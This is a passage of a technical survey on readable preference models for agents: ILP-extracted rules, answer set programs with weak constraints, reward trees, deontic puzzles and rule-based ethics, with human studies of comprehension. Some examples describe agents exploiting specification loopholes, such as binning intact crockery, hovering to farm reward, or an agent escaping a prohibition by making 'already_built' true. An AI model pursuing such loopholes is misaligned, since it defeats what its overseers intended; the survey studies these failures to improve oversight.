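Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, extracted a readable program for a simulated car in a small street scene with two pedestrians. The car's designers had trained it to put pedestrians' safety above that of its passengers and above reaching its destination. From 4,000 examples, ILASP took about five seconds to learn three rules that covered roughly 70% of them. Under the first rule, the car moves fast in a direction if its destination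 is more than one square away and a pedestrian is more than two squares away in that direction. The third rule, which is harder to read, makes the car move slowly in a direction V1 if its destination is more than two squares away in that direction and `not ped_pos(V1,V3), distance(V3)` holds. Because V3 can be any distance, this condition holds whenever there is at least one distance at which no pedestrian stands, which is nearly always, so the rule is not limited to streets without pedestrians, as it might appear to be.

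In July 2026, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, applied the approach to three harder simulations. In Intersection, a car crosses a junction with up to 14 other vehicles. In RWARE, two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and in Simple Adversary, two agents guard a landmark against a third. The researchers extracted rules at several points during training and measured an "activation rate" for each action $a$:

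$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules derive } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

In the warehouse, the overall rate at which the rules derived the robots' actual action rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. This rate is more lenient than fidelity because it ignores cases in which the rules derive an action that the agent did not take, so rules that allowed every action in every situation would score 100%.

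The rate for single actions is more informative. It grew considerably during training for picking up or putting down a shelf, but hardly changed for movements. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to describe because the robots can replace one with another. For example, three left turns have the same effect as one right turn. The rules for loading also held up best when the researchers tested them on behaviour in larger warehouses.

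### Counting what a disagreement costs

A wrong turn that wastes a second and one that knocks over a cup lower fidelity by the same amount. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, works out what disagreement can cost in reward. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total of discounted rewards, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a single reward, and $\varepsilon$ the share of situations in which the program's action differs from the network's, weighted by how often and how early the network meets them. Then

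$$J(\text{network}) - J(\text{program}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a disagreement of 30% gives a bound of 6,000 on the difference in return between the two policies. The returns of any two policies in this setting differ by at most 200, so the bound is uninformative until agreement exceeds 99%.

A second calculation counts only the situations where the program and the network differ, and weights each by how much reward the network's action would have gained there. In a simulated task with a key and a locked door, this certificate was typically about 13,700 times tighter. It requires a complete model of the environment, which was available for this task because it has only 16,944 reachable situations, but nobody has such a model of a real kitchen.

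Garrido-Merchán's programs are written in Prolog as ordered lists in which the first rule that applies decides the action. In a similar task on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, nine rules were enough, and they worked almost as well on grids of 6 by 6 and 16 by 16. Decision trees that referred to exact squares failed completely on the new sizes. The list of rules is short partly because it uses background knowledge. One predicate, `nav`, searches for the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal, so a rule can refer to the next step along it. In tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the inputs are a few continuous measurements, the method had no such relations to use and earned less reward than a decision tree in all 15 runs.

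Garrido-Merchán also lets an optimiser edit the extracted rules and keep every edit that increases the reward. In the two-room task, the edited programs beat networks with a limited training budget in all 15 runs. An edited program is a good candidate to replace the network, but it no longer explains the network, because the edits change what the program does.

### Are the rules the agent's goals?

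The simulated car shows that extracted rules can leave out something an agent was trained to do. Its designers chose the rewards, so they know that avoiding obstacles was one of its objectives, and it never hit one in 1,000 test runs. The three extracted rules do not mention obstacles, although ILASP could have used the obstacles' positions. Someone who took these rules for the car's goals would have concluded that avoiding obstacles was not one of them. When Veronese and colleagues used the rules to drive the car, it hit an obstacle about once in every three runs. Most of these collisions happened under a default action that they had added for situations no rule covered.

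Agents with the same goal can also produce different rules. The two guards in Simple Adversary received the same kind of reward, but Veronese and colleagues found that the actions derived from the guards' rules differed almost as much from each other as from those derived from the intruder's rules. This is probably because each guard covered a different landmark. The rules reflect this division of labour, so a reader who saw only the rules might mistake the partners for opponents.

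The reverse happens too, since one rule can fit several goals. Suppose the household robot always works slowly when there is a cup on the table. The rule "work carefully if there is a cup" predicts its behaviour perfectly. Training may have led it to avoid breakages, noise, or the complaints that follow a breakage, and on an ordinary evening all three goals lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when the cup is plastic, and so can clatter but not break, or when nobody is home to complain. Testing the robot in those situations would show which goal fits, but rules learned only from ordinary evenings can't distinguish between the goals.

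## Can people tell from the program what the agent will pursue?

If the robot plans with the program itself, nobody has to ask whether the program matches a network, because the program determines which plan wins. A person who reads it may still not be able to tell which plan that is. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Logic Programming at 30*, write that logic programs "can be easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language. People who call a program readable or inspectable may have any of four abilities in mind:

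- **Understanding each rule:** knowing, for example, that `:~ broken(X), owned(X). [1@2, X]` penalises every broken thing that counts as owned.
- **Predicting the whole program:** working out which of two plans it ranks higher, or which of all possible plans comes first.
- **Proving a property:** showing that something holds in every case, including cases nobody has thought of.
- **Editing:** changing a line and knowing which rankings will change.

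Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. Someone can understand both of the robot's preference rules and still not foresee that it will break a guest's cup.

### The case for logic programs

Every predicate in a logic program, even one that a learning system invents and calls `p1`, has a name and either a definition or a list of facts, so a reader can examine the program line by line. The 4,096 numbers that feed the last layer of a reward model have no such definitions.

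Designers also have more control over what an ILP system can learn than over what a neural network can learn. They choose the vocabulary, limit the length of the rules, and can put a requirement into the background knowledge to exclude any program that contradicts it. In deep learning, designers usually penalize violations during training, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out. ILP also gives a weaker guarantee if the requirement comes only from examples and the system may ignore some of them as errors.

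Renaming `cup` to `c17` throughout the data changes only that name in the rules ILP learns, but reversing a single example can produce a completely different program. All these advantages depend on data that already consist of facts. Neural networks do far better on images, sound and free text, and systems that combine the two approaches tend to lose much of what makes ILP easy to check.

### Proving something about the guest's cup

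To prove that a program has a property, one can add the opposite of the property and look for a contradiction. Suppose the designer wants to know whether everything that belongs to somebody counts as owned. The opposite is that some thing belongs to someone and is not owned, which takes two lines with made-up names:

```
belongs_to(thing, someone).
:- owned(thing).
```

Under the broad definition, `owned(X) :- belongs_to(X, P).`, the program derives `owned(thing)` from the first line, and the second line forbids it. No answer set is left, so the property holds. Nothing else in the program mentions `thing` or `someone`, so the same derivation works for any object and any owner. (The designer should first confirm that the program has an answer set without these two lines, or the result means nothing.)

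Under the narrow definition, the derivation also needs `resident(someone)`, which no line of the program supplies. The solver therefore finds an answer set, so the property fails. The designer can find the fault this way without having to think of Gus or his cup.

Answering a question about how plans rank takes two runs of the solver. To find out whether any of the best plans breaks the cup, the designer runs the program once as it stands and once with `:- not broken(cup).` added, which keeps only the plans that break it. Under the narrow definition, the lowest penalties are (0, 2) in both runs, so at least one of the best plans breaks the cup. Under the broad definition, they rise from (0, 9) to (1, 2) when the line is added, so none of the best plans breaks it.

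This result covers only one evening. To cover every evening, the check has to compare two plans for the same table and look for a case in which the wrong one wins. Simply letting the solver choose what is on the table would not work, because it would choose the evening with the lowest penalties, probably one with nothing fragile out.

Such checks are very hard in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks. In practice, rules without `not`, like the definition of `owned`, are usually easy to check. Around 2020, methods that could settle such questions completely for neural networks worked only on networks with up to a few thousand units.

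A correct proof can still mislead the designer. The property "The robot never breaks an owned thing if another plan breaks none" is true under both definitions, because it uses `owned` in the same sense as the program. The designer could prove it under the narrow definition, and the robot would still break Gus's cup. The earlier check worked because it expressed ownership with `belongs_to`, which does not depend on the faulty definition.

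### Which edits have a known effect?

How far an edit can reach depends on the kind of line:

| New line | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | removes answer sets, never creates any |
| Weak constraint at a new lowest level | breaks ties, leaves every other ranking as it was |
| Weak constraint at a new highest level | can reverse the ranking of any two answer sets |
| Ordinary rule | can add, remove or change answer sets |

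Retraining a reward model on a few new comparisons gives no such guarantees, because the model's scores for unrelated outputs may also shift. But even a hard constraint can have an unwelcome result, since once it removes the best plan, the robot carries out the next best, which people may not have checked.

### What readers can do with learned rules

Finding out whether people can predict a program's conclusions requires experiments. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard called "ultra-strong" machine learning, which requires a system to teach people what it has learned so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also says that comprehensibility should be tested by seeing whether people can use an explanation correctly.

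Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, ran the first such test of learned logic programs. Their first experiment used answers from 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course, excluding nine others who did not finish or mostly answered "don't know". Each student saw a family tree and four programs that defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with the name of each relation replaced by `p`. One version of the ancestor program had four rules. The first two made `p1` link any father or mother to their child. The third made `p` hold wherever `p1` did. The fourth was recursive, using `p` to define `p`. If `p1` linked X to Z and `p` linked Z to Y, then `p` also linked X to Y.

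Students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` held for two named people. From the published scores, the average works out at about 6.2 out of 7 for great-grandparent and 4.2 for ancestor. The great-grandparent program had up to eight rules and the ancestor program only four, so length was a poor guide to difficulty. (Ancestor always came last, so tiredness may have played a part.)

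Students who recognised what `p` meant did much better. On the ancestor program, the 32 who named `p` correctly averaged 5.75, and the 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Telling students to think of a name before they answered did not help.

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a reaction between invented chemicals. Twenty-two students tried to work out the rule from examples, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, and 5.24 after reading the rules an ILP system had learned from the same examples. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

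This is good evidence that people can learn something from readable rules that they would not have found for themselves. However, the readers knew Prolog, the program had four rules without exceptions, and the two groups together still got about a third of the answers wrong. They also only had to decide whether a relation held, whereas someone reading a preference model has to work out which outcome the agent ranks first.

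### Rules that make people worse

Learned rules can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands. Players took turns claiming nine territories, and won by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions, and answered 15 more. During training, one group also saw computer-generated explanations from learned rules, in words and pictures.

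A well-chosen predicate saves the reader most of the work of imagining possible moves. For example, the short rule for winning in two moves uses the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The player chooses a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none. An earlier system had learned to play without this idea, so a person applying its rules has to imagine a move, then every reply, then every answer to each reply.

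Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how many programs a reader would have to consider to learn the rules. For $n$ rules built from $m$ templates with up to $j$ conditions each and $p$ predicates, that number is

$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

One limit is the number of possible programs, which each extra rule multiplies by 4,000 when there are four templates, two conditions per rule and ten predicates. The other is the mental effort of applying the rules, which has to be clearly lower than the effort of solving the problem directly. In trials, people who received explanations within both limits did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those whose explanations fell outside the limits did significantly worse.

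*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found that people understood learned concepts better when taught them in order of increasing complexity.

Translating a program's rules into fluent English may not be enough for people to understand them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models explain learned programs for finding faults in electrical circuits, and had other language models grade the explanations. The graders preferred them to the hand-made templates of earlier studies. The researchers then tested 144 people, giving 40 no explanation, 62 an explanation written by the language models, and 42 a short one written by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of three kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well, the expert's explanations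 helped with circuits, but the language models' longer ones did not. Those models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may explain better, but high grades from other models would not be enough to show it.

### Does this specification guarantee a win?

The experiments closest to checking an agent's goals used temporal logic, which describes what must be true throughout a period of time or at some point during it. For example, a specification might require a robot to stay away from its opponents for the first 20 steps and to reach a flag by step 25. Both requirements are easy to understand, but a plan that satisfies them can still run into an opponent at step 22.

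Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to find gaps of this kind. Each person saw 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the stationary red players. For each specification, people chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and loses. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees.

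People were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always answering that a specification guaranteed one would have scored about 50%. People leaned towards that answer, and were mostly right when the specification guaranteed a win and mostly wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped after finding one winning plan, instead of considering every plan that the specification allowed.

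Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected accuracy, although people said they preferred the English version. Familiarity with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications, helped only modestly. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Siu and colleagues also looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made systems interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

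In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to engage more with the specifications. Two of the three groups had to draw example routes before answering, either three that satisfied the specification and won or one that satisfied it and lost. One of these groups also learned immediately whether a route satisfied the specification. The 55 participants averaged 65% accuracy on questions with only two possible answers. Accuracy was 62% for people who drew nothing, 66% for those who drew without feedback and 67% for those who drew with it. These differences were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people took.

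One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for ways it could get caught while obeying the rules, a method that seems better suited to the task. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a computer find and display them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. Its authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful for correcting their own formulas.

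In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example runs as acceptable or not instead of reading formulas. Each label rules out every formula that disagrees with it. However, the demonstration used a simulated person.

### Would people do better with weak constraints?

None of these experiments tested weak constraints, so how well their results apply depends on how similar the reader's task is to the ones tested. Comparing two finished plans should be easier than judging a whole specification, because the reader only has to add up the penalties and compare them level by level. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. They did better, though they also had more training and only two answers to choose from.

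Predicting which plan the robot will choose looks at least as hard as the capture-the-flag task. In that task, a single losing plan was enough to show that a specification was unsafe. With weak constraints, the reader must also rule out every better plan, as the solver does. Weak constraints can avoid nested time intervals and unfamiliar symbols, but the English versions in Siu's experiment also removed the symbols, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

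Priority levels may also make a program harder to understand. Muggleton and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared independent rules with ordered lists, in which a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. People who read the independent rules were three times as accurate at describing what the rules picked out as people who read the ordered lists.

### Why short rules still surprise people

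Exceptions can depend on other exceptions. Suppose the robot's program contains these rules:

```
fragile(X)  :- glass(X), not tempered(X).
tempered(X) :- oven_safe(X), not cracked(X).
cracked(X)  :- dropped(X), not inspected(X).
```

When someone drops an oven-safe glass dish, the program derives that it is cracked, therefore not tempered, and therefore fragile. If someone then records that they inspected the dish, the program no longer treats it as fragile, and the robot stops protecting it. That is safe only if the dish passed the inspection. The rule about fragile things doesn't mention inspections, so a reader has to follow three uses of `not` to see the connection.

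A priority level can make everything below it irrelevant. If the designer ranks time above scratches and measures time in minutes, many plans will tie on time, and the program will choose the one with the fewest scratches. If someone changes the unit to milliseconds, plans will almost never tie, so scratches will almost never matter. The line about scratches stays in the program, so a reader could easily think that the robot will still avoid them.

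The best plan can also satisfy every rule in a way that nobody intended. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives an example based on the Town Musicians of Bremen. In its program, a manager either sells each donkey or keeps it as a musician, and can sell only the old ones. There are two old donkeys, and the manager wants at most one musician. A hard constraint that sets this limit still allows one donkey to play. If the manager instead writes a weak constraint that adds a penalty of 1 for each musician, the solver sells both donkeys, because having no musicians gives the lowest penalty.

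The same thing can happen with the household robot. If the bin is nearer than the kitchen and the robot can carry things to either, the best way to clear the table quickly without breaking anything is to throw the crockery away intact. A reader may understand every line of the program and still miss this plan, because nothing in it shows that a rule is missing.

### Asking the program why

Software can explain an answer set, so readers do not have to work all this out in their heads. Eiter and colleagues survey tools that show which rules and facts led to a conclusion, as a diagram or in simple English. If a reader asks why `owned(cup)` does not hold, such a tool could show that the cup belongs to Gus and that there is no evidence that Gus is a resident, which would direct the reader to the narrow definition. Some methods also explain why one result holds instead of another by finding the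 rules that would have to be removed to get the other result.

Explaining why a plan is the best one is harder. Of the six kinds of question that Eiter and colleagues match with existing methods, this is the only one that no method addresses directly. They suggest an indirect route: add a constraint that demands a strictly lower penalty, then ask why no answer set is left. For the robot's careful plan under the broad definition, with penalties of (0, 9), the explanation would run as follows:

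1. A better plan must break nothing that is owned and take less than nine minutes.
2. The only plan that takes less than nine minutes is the fast one.
3. The fast plan breaks the cup, and the cup counts as owned.

Few tools can do this in practice. Only one of the eight in the survey supports weak constraints, and it is a debugger for programmers. Explanations for large programs can also be slow to compute and too long to take in. Eiter and colleagues say it is unclear how to present sets of conflicting rules to non-experts. They suggest that language models could put them into plain English, but the circuit experiment is a reason to test these plain-English versions on readers.

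These tools are most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. A person who sees the robot put a plate in the bin can ask why and will get a good answer. Before the robot acts, the person has to think to ask about the bin, or look through many good plans listed by the solver.

### Reward trees

Some readable preference models keep the numbers. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2022), Bewley and Lecue learn a scalar reward in the form of a decision tree. At each moment, the tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about measurements such as distance or speed, and the answers lead to a leaf with a fixed reward. If a run spends $N_x$ time steps in leaf $x$, and that leaf pays $r_x$ per step, the total is

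$$\sum_x N_x\, r_x$$

A tree for the household robot might have three leaves:

| Is the robot within 30 cm of the cup? | Is it moving at 0.2 m/s or more? | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | −6 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | (not asked) | 0 |

A reader can see that one fast second near the cup cancels out six slow ones. They can find the reward for any moment by following one path, with no exceptions or priority levels to check. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the total reward.

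The tree can surprise its readers too. Over an evening of fixed length, the robot gets the most reward by hovering slowly beside the cup and never clearing the table. Each leaf looks reasonable, and readers can see the problem only by adding up the rewards over time.

People train these trees by comparing pairs of runs. The algorithm first estimates a score for each run from the comparisons, then spreads the score evenly over the run's time steps and gives each leaf the average of the steps that fall into it. Suppose run A consists of ten slow seconds near the cup and has a score of 10, while run B consists of five slow and five fast seconds and has a score of 0. Each second of A counts as 1 and each second of B as 0. The slow leaf gets (10 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 0.67, and the fast leaf gets 0. The tree's totals for the two runs are about 6.7 and 3.3. The order is right, but the gap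 is smaller because B's slow seconds also count as 0, which lowers the slow leaf's average. To grow the tree, the algorithm repeatedly makes the split that reduces the error most, up to a set number of leaves.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four standard tasks and used case studies to show how the trees help find faults in a reward. Case studies by a method's designers are weaker evidence than tests on other readers. Decision trees gave no significant advantage in Siu's experiment, although those trees represented specifications rather than rewards. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, use preferences to choose among readable policies instead of learning a readable reward, but tested this only on synthetic preferences.

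A tree like this is easiest to edit when the preference concerns a measurable quantity. To make the robot more cautious, the designer can lower one reward or widen the 30 cm zone. Either edit changes the reward only for moments in that zone. Ownership is harder to add. If the tree receives only distances and speeds, no threshold separates Gus's cup from Ana's, so somebody has to supply ownership as another input and again choose between the narrow definition and the broad one.

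## Can obligations and human values be written as rules?

The household robot's program has so far ranked plans by what they break and how long they take. People also expect each other to keep promises, own up to damage and let ambulances pass. People can break these obligations, so hard constraints don't fit them, and breaking one often creates another, which a simple penalty doesn't capture. Someone who breaks a guest's cup, for example, ought to tell the guest.

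### The cottage fence

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally proposed a formal logic of "ought" in the 1920s, and Georg Henrik von Wright introduced standard deontic logic, the best-known system, in the early 1950s. Logicians test such systems on short puzzles. One of these, which Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, takes from a 1996 paper by Prakken and Sergot, has three rules about a cottage:

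1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only after someone has broken another obligation. The third is an exception to the first. If an inland cottage has a fence, most people would conclude that the owner has broken the first rule and should at least paint the fence white.

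Standard deontic logic cannot reach this conclusion without contradicting itself. It writes $Op$ for "p is obligatory" and includes three principles:

- If $p$ logically implies $q$, then $Op$ implies $Oq$.
- If $p$ and $q$ are both obligatory, so is $p \wedge q$.
- If $p$ is obligatory, its opposite is not: $Op \rightarrow \neg O\neg p$.

Let $f$ mean that there is a fence and $w$ that there is a white fence. The first rule gives $O\neg f$. Since the fence exists, the second rule gives $Ow$. A white fence is a fence, so the first principle turns $Ow$ into $Of$, which contradicts $O\neg f$ under the third principle. Giving up the third principle would not help, because the second principle would still combine the two obligations into $O(f \wedge \neg f)$. A contradiction implies every statement, so the first principle would then make everything obligatory, a result logicians call "deontic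 explosion".

The problem arises because the logic defines "obligatory" as "true in every ideal world". No ideal world has a fence around an inland cottage, so ideal worlds cannot be used to determine which fence colour is least bad. That requires ranking the non-ideal worlds, which weak constraints can do.

### Six kinds of obligation

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) starts with a set of rules that every program shares. For each action, the program guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints remove every answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent skips an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. Weak constraints at level 1 add a penalty of 1 for each obligation or prohibition, to keep the program from adding unnecessary ones.

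The reasons come from weak constraints at higher levels, which penalise answer sets that lack an obligation they should contain. Hatschka and colleagues distinguish six kinds. In ASP-Core-2 notation, with a final term so that each line counts separately, they look like this:

| Kind | Example | Weak constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Mail the letter. | `:~ -obl(mail). [1@2, a]` |
| Conditional | Wear a suit at a formal event. | `:~ -obl(suit), formal. [1@2, b]` |
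| Either-or | Bring dessert or salad. | `:~ -obl(dessert), -obl(salad). [1@2, c]` |
| All or nothing | Buy lettuce and dressing. | `:~ not both. [1@2, d]` |
| With an exception | Use cutlery, except for asparagus. | `:~ -obl(cutlery), not asparagus. [1@2, e]` |
| Contrary-to-duty | If you miss the meeting, tell your boss. | `:~ -do(meeting), -obl(tell). [1@2, f]` |

The fourth line also needs a rule that derives `both` when buying lettuce and buying dressing are both obligatory. It gives no credit for buying only one of them, since dressing is no use without lettuce.

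The last two patterns are enough for the fence:

```
:~ -forb(fence), not by_sea. [1@2, fence]
:~ do(fence), -obl(white), not by_sea. [1@2, white]
do(fence) :- do(white).
```

If an inland cottage already has a fence, the program cannot forbid it, so the first line adds a penalty of 1. The second line adds another penalty unless the program makes white paint obligatory, so the best answer set contains that obligation. If the cottage is by the sea, neither line applies, and the fence can be any colour.

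It would be easy to mistake the second rule for an exception and write "no fence unless it is white". The level 2 penalties for an inland cottage show the difference:

| Outcome | Contrary-to-duty obligation | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 0 | 0 |
| White fence | 1 | 0 |
| Fence of another colour | 2 | 1 |

A white fence is as acceptable as no fence under the exception, whereas under the contrary-to-duty obligation, painting the fence white is an improvement but the fence still shouldn't be there.

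Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, use hard constraints instead and drop them once a violation has occurred. Their pattern for a prohibition would look like this:

```
already_built :- fence, not already_built.
```

This line removes every answer set with a fence unless another rule derives `already_built`, in which case it has no effect. This works well for judging an existing situation but less well for an agent choosing a plan, because a dropped prohibition no longer counts against anything. If the agent's own actions could make `already_built` true, the agent could escape the prohibition without penalty.

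### Dinner or the hospital

Obligations can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. In a puzzle known as Plato's dilemma, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner when their child suddenly needs to go to the hospital. There is no time for both. Hatschka and colleagues put the hospital at level 3 and dinner at level 2:

```
happens(emergency).
:~ -obl(help), happens(emergency). [1@3, help]
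:~ -obl(meet). [1@2, meet]
:- do(help), do(meet).
```

The hard constraint in the last line rules out doing both, and since the agent must do whatever is obligatory, it also rules out having both obligations. That leaves three main candidates:

| Obligation in the answer set | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meet the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

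Helping the child wins at level 3. A fourth candidate also forbids the dinner. It ties with helping the child at levels 3 and 2 but loses at level 1 because the prohibition is unnecessary. Without the emergency, the first weak constraint doesn't apply, and the program makes the dinner obligatory.

The winning answer set contains `-obl(meet)`, as if the promise had lapsed. In this encoding, "obligatory" means "part of the best available response", so an outweighed promise disappears from the conclusions and leaves only a penalty at level 2. Anyone who thinks the friend is owed an apology has to add that as a contrary-to-duty obligation:

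```
:~ -do(meet), -obl(apologise). [1@2, apologise]
```

The agent now goes to the hospital and has to apologise for missing dinner.

Choosing the levels is harder when there are many obligations. Hatschka and colleagues give level 2 to obligations that outrank no others, level 3 to those that outrank only obligations at level 2, and so on. This also ranks obligations that nobody has compared. Suppose a household decides that answering the door matters more than watering the plants, and doesn't think to compare either with protecting the cup. Watering the plants and protecting the cup both get level 2 and answering the door gets level 3, so the robot will sacrifice the cup to reach the door.

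The programs can also grow large. Hatschka and colleagues needed many weak constraints just to ban eating ghosts in the video game Pac-Man. Obligations to maintain a condition are awkward to write as rules too. An agent told to "see to it that the child stays dry" must not splash the child, and may also have to keep the child indoors when it is about to rain.

### Learning principles from ethicists' verdicts

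In all these programs, a person decided which obligation comes first. Anderson and Anderson (2014) built GenEth to learn such priorities from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, using ILP. In their main example, the decision is whether a car should take control from its driver. An ethicist describes each option with a whole number for each of five features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

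Suppose a driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), and not taking control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist says the car should take control, so GenEth records the difference, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), as a positive example and the reverse as a negative one. GenEth starts with a principle that accepts any difference, then raises the minimums for individual features until the principle rejects every negative example. If the principle then also rejects a positive example, GenEth adds an alternative set of minimums that accepts it.

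If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports the contradiction. The ethicist then has to withdraw a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale. This is a practical way to find a missing predicate.

From six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It is better at staying in lane.
- It is better at preventing collisions.
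- It is better at preventing harm.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

This principle is short enough to check by hand, and checking it reveals a serious fault. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane, the car could take control and steer back, which would keep it in lane but hit the pedestrian. The first condition favours taking control, and the third favours leaving the driver alone, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding harm to someone. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and adding this one would force GenEth to change the first condition.

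Anderson and Anderson chose rules partly because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture every relationship between duties. But in these six cases, a weighted sum that counts lane and harm twice and the other three features once agrees with every verdict. It would also leave the driver in control in the pedestrian example, although nobody chose the relative weights it gives to lane and harm.

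To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions each about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether to try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, GenEth had learned from the cases in about 60% of the questions, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 (85%). The ethicists disagreed most about the patient who refuses treatment, which suggests that agreement may be lower on the questions where people would most want guidance.

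### Agents that weigh the penalty

Sometimes an agent should break a rule, as an ambulance driver does at a red light. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, December 2025) presents a planner that allows for this. Its designers write policies in a special language, attach penalties to them and translate both into answer set programs. In a simulated town with 14 locations, most violations carry a penalty of 1 to 3 points. Exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph or more adds 3 points, as does entering a "Do not enter" street.

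Whoever controls the agent declares an emergency or a non-emergency. In an emergency, travel time has the higher priority level and penalties break ties. Otherwise, the order is reversed. For the same trip, the two settings gave these plans:

| Setting | What the agent does | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | enters a forbidden street and speeds on all four stretches | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | takes a longer route and waits for a stopped school bus | 0 | 67 |

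The output lists which rule the agent broke at each step and the penalty for breaking it, so a reader can see where the 15 points came from. Tummala and Inclezan say that plain weak constraints would make this difficult.

A three-point penalty seemed too small for endangering people, so they raised the penalty for ignoring pedestrians or a stopped school bus to 50 and added a hard constraint against any plan that incurs it. In an emergency, an earlier planner looked only for the shortest plan and drove through a crossing while people were on it, whereas the new planner stops.

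Before it stops, though, the agent drives towards those pedestrians at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. The speeding penalty is capped at 3 points, so it is no higher at 85 mph than at 45, and the hard constraint covers only the rules about pedestrians and school buses. The program can therefore prove that its plan never "harms" anyone, but only in a sense of the word that few people would accept. The penalties were only illustrative, and a designer could easily add higher ones for extreme speeds, but only after noticing that they were missing.

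The planner is also slow. With eleven speeds to choose from, it took 13 to 19 seconds to plan a six-step trip.

### Context

The planner's treatment of harm illustrates a general objection, that a rule that works in the situations its author imagined may give a bad answer in others. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point about numerical rewards in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. When people judge how well a response follows its instructions, they judge one kind of goodness in one setting, so a reward model fitted to those judgements is unlikely to work well elsewhere.

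The usual reply is that logic programs can state defaults and exceptions. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that applies to every car except police cars, which may go as fast as is safe. A designer can add ambulances later without rewriting the rest, but until someone thinks of them, the speed limit applies to them in full. A reward model also scores unfamiliar situations, and its score might be better or worse than the default. Unlike with a reward model, though, a reader can search the program for ambulances and find that no line mentions them.

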